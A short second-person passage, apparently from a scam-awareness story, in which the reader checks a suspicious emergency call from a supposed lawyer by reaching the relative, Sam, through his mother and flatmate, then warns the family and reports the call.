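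You call Sam's mother, despite the lawyer's request. She doesn't know where Sam is, but she has his flatmate's number. At 7.55 the flatmate walks into the kitchen, where Sam is cooking with headphones on, and hands him the phone. You tell him what happened, warn the rest of the family in case the scammers try them next, and report the call.

If the flatmate hadn't been able to find Sam, you would have called the police station the lawyer named, using a number you looked up yourself. You wouldn't have sent money until someone you trusted had confirmed the story.
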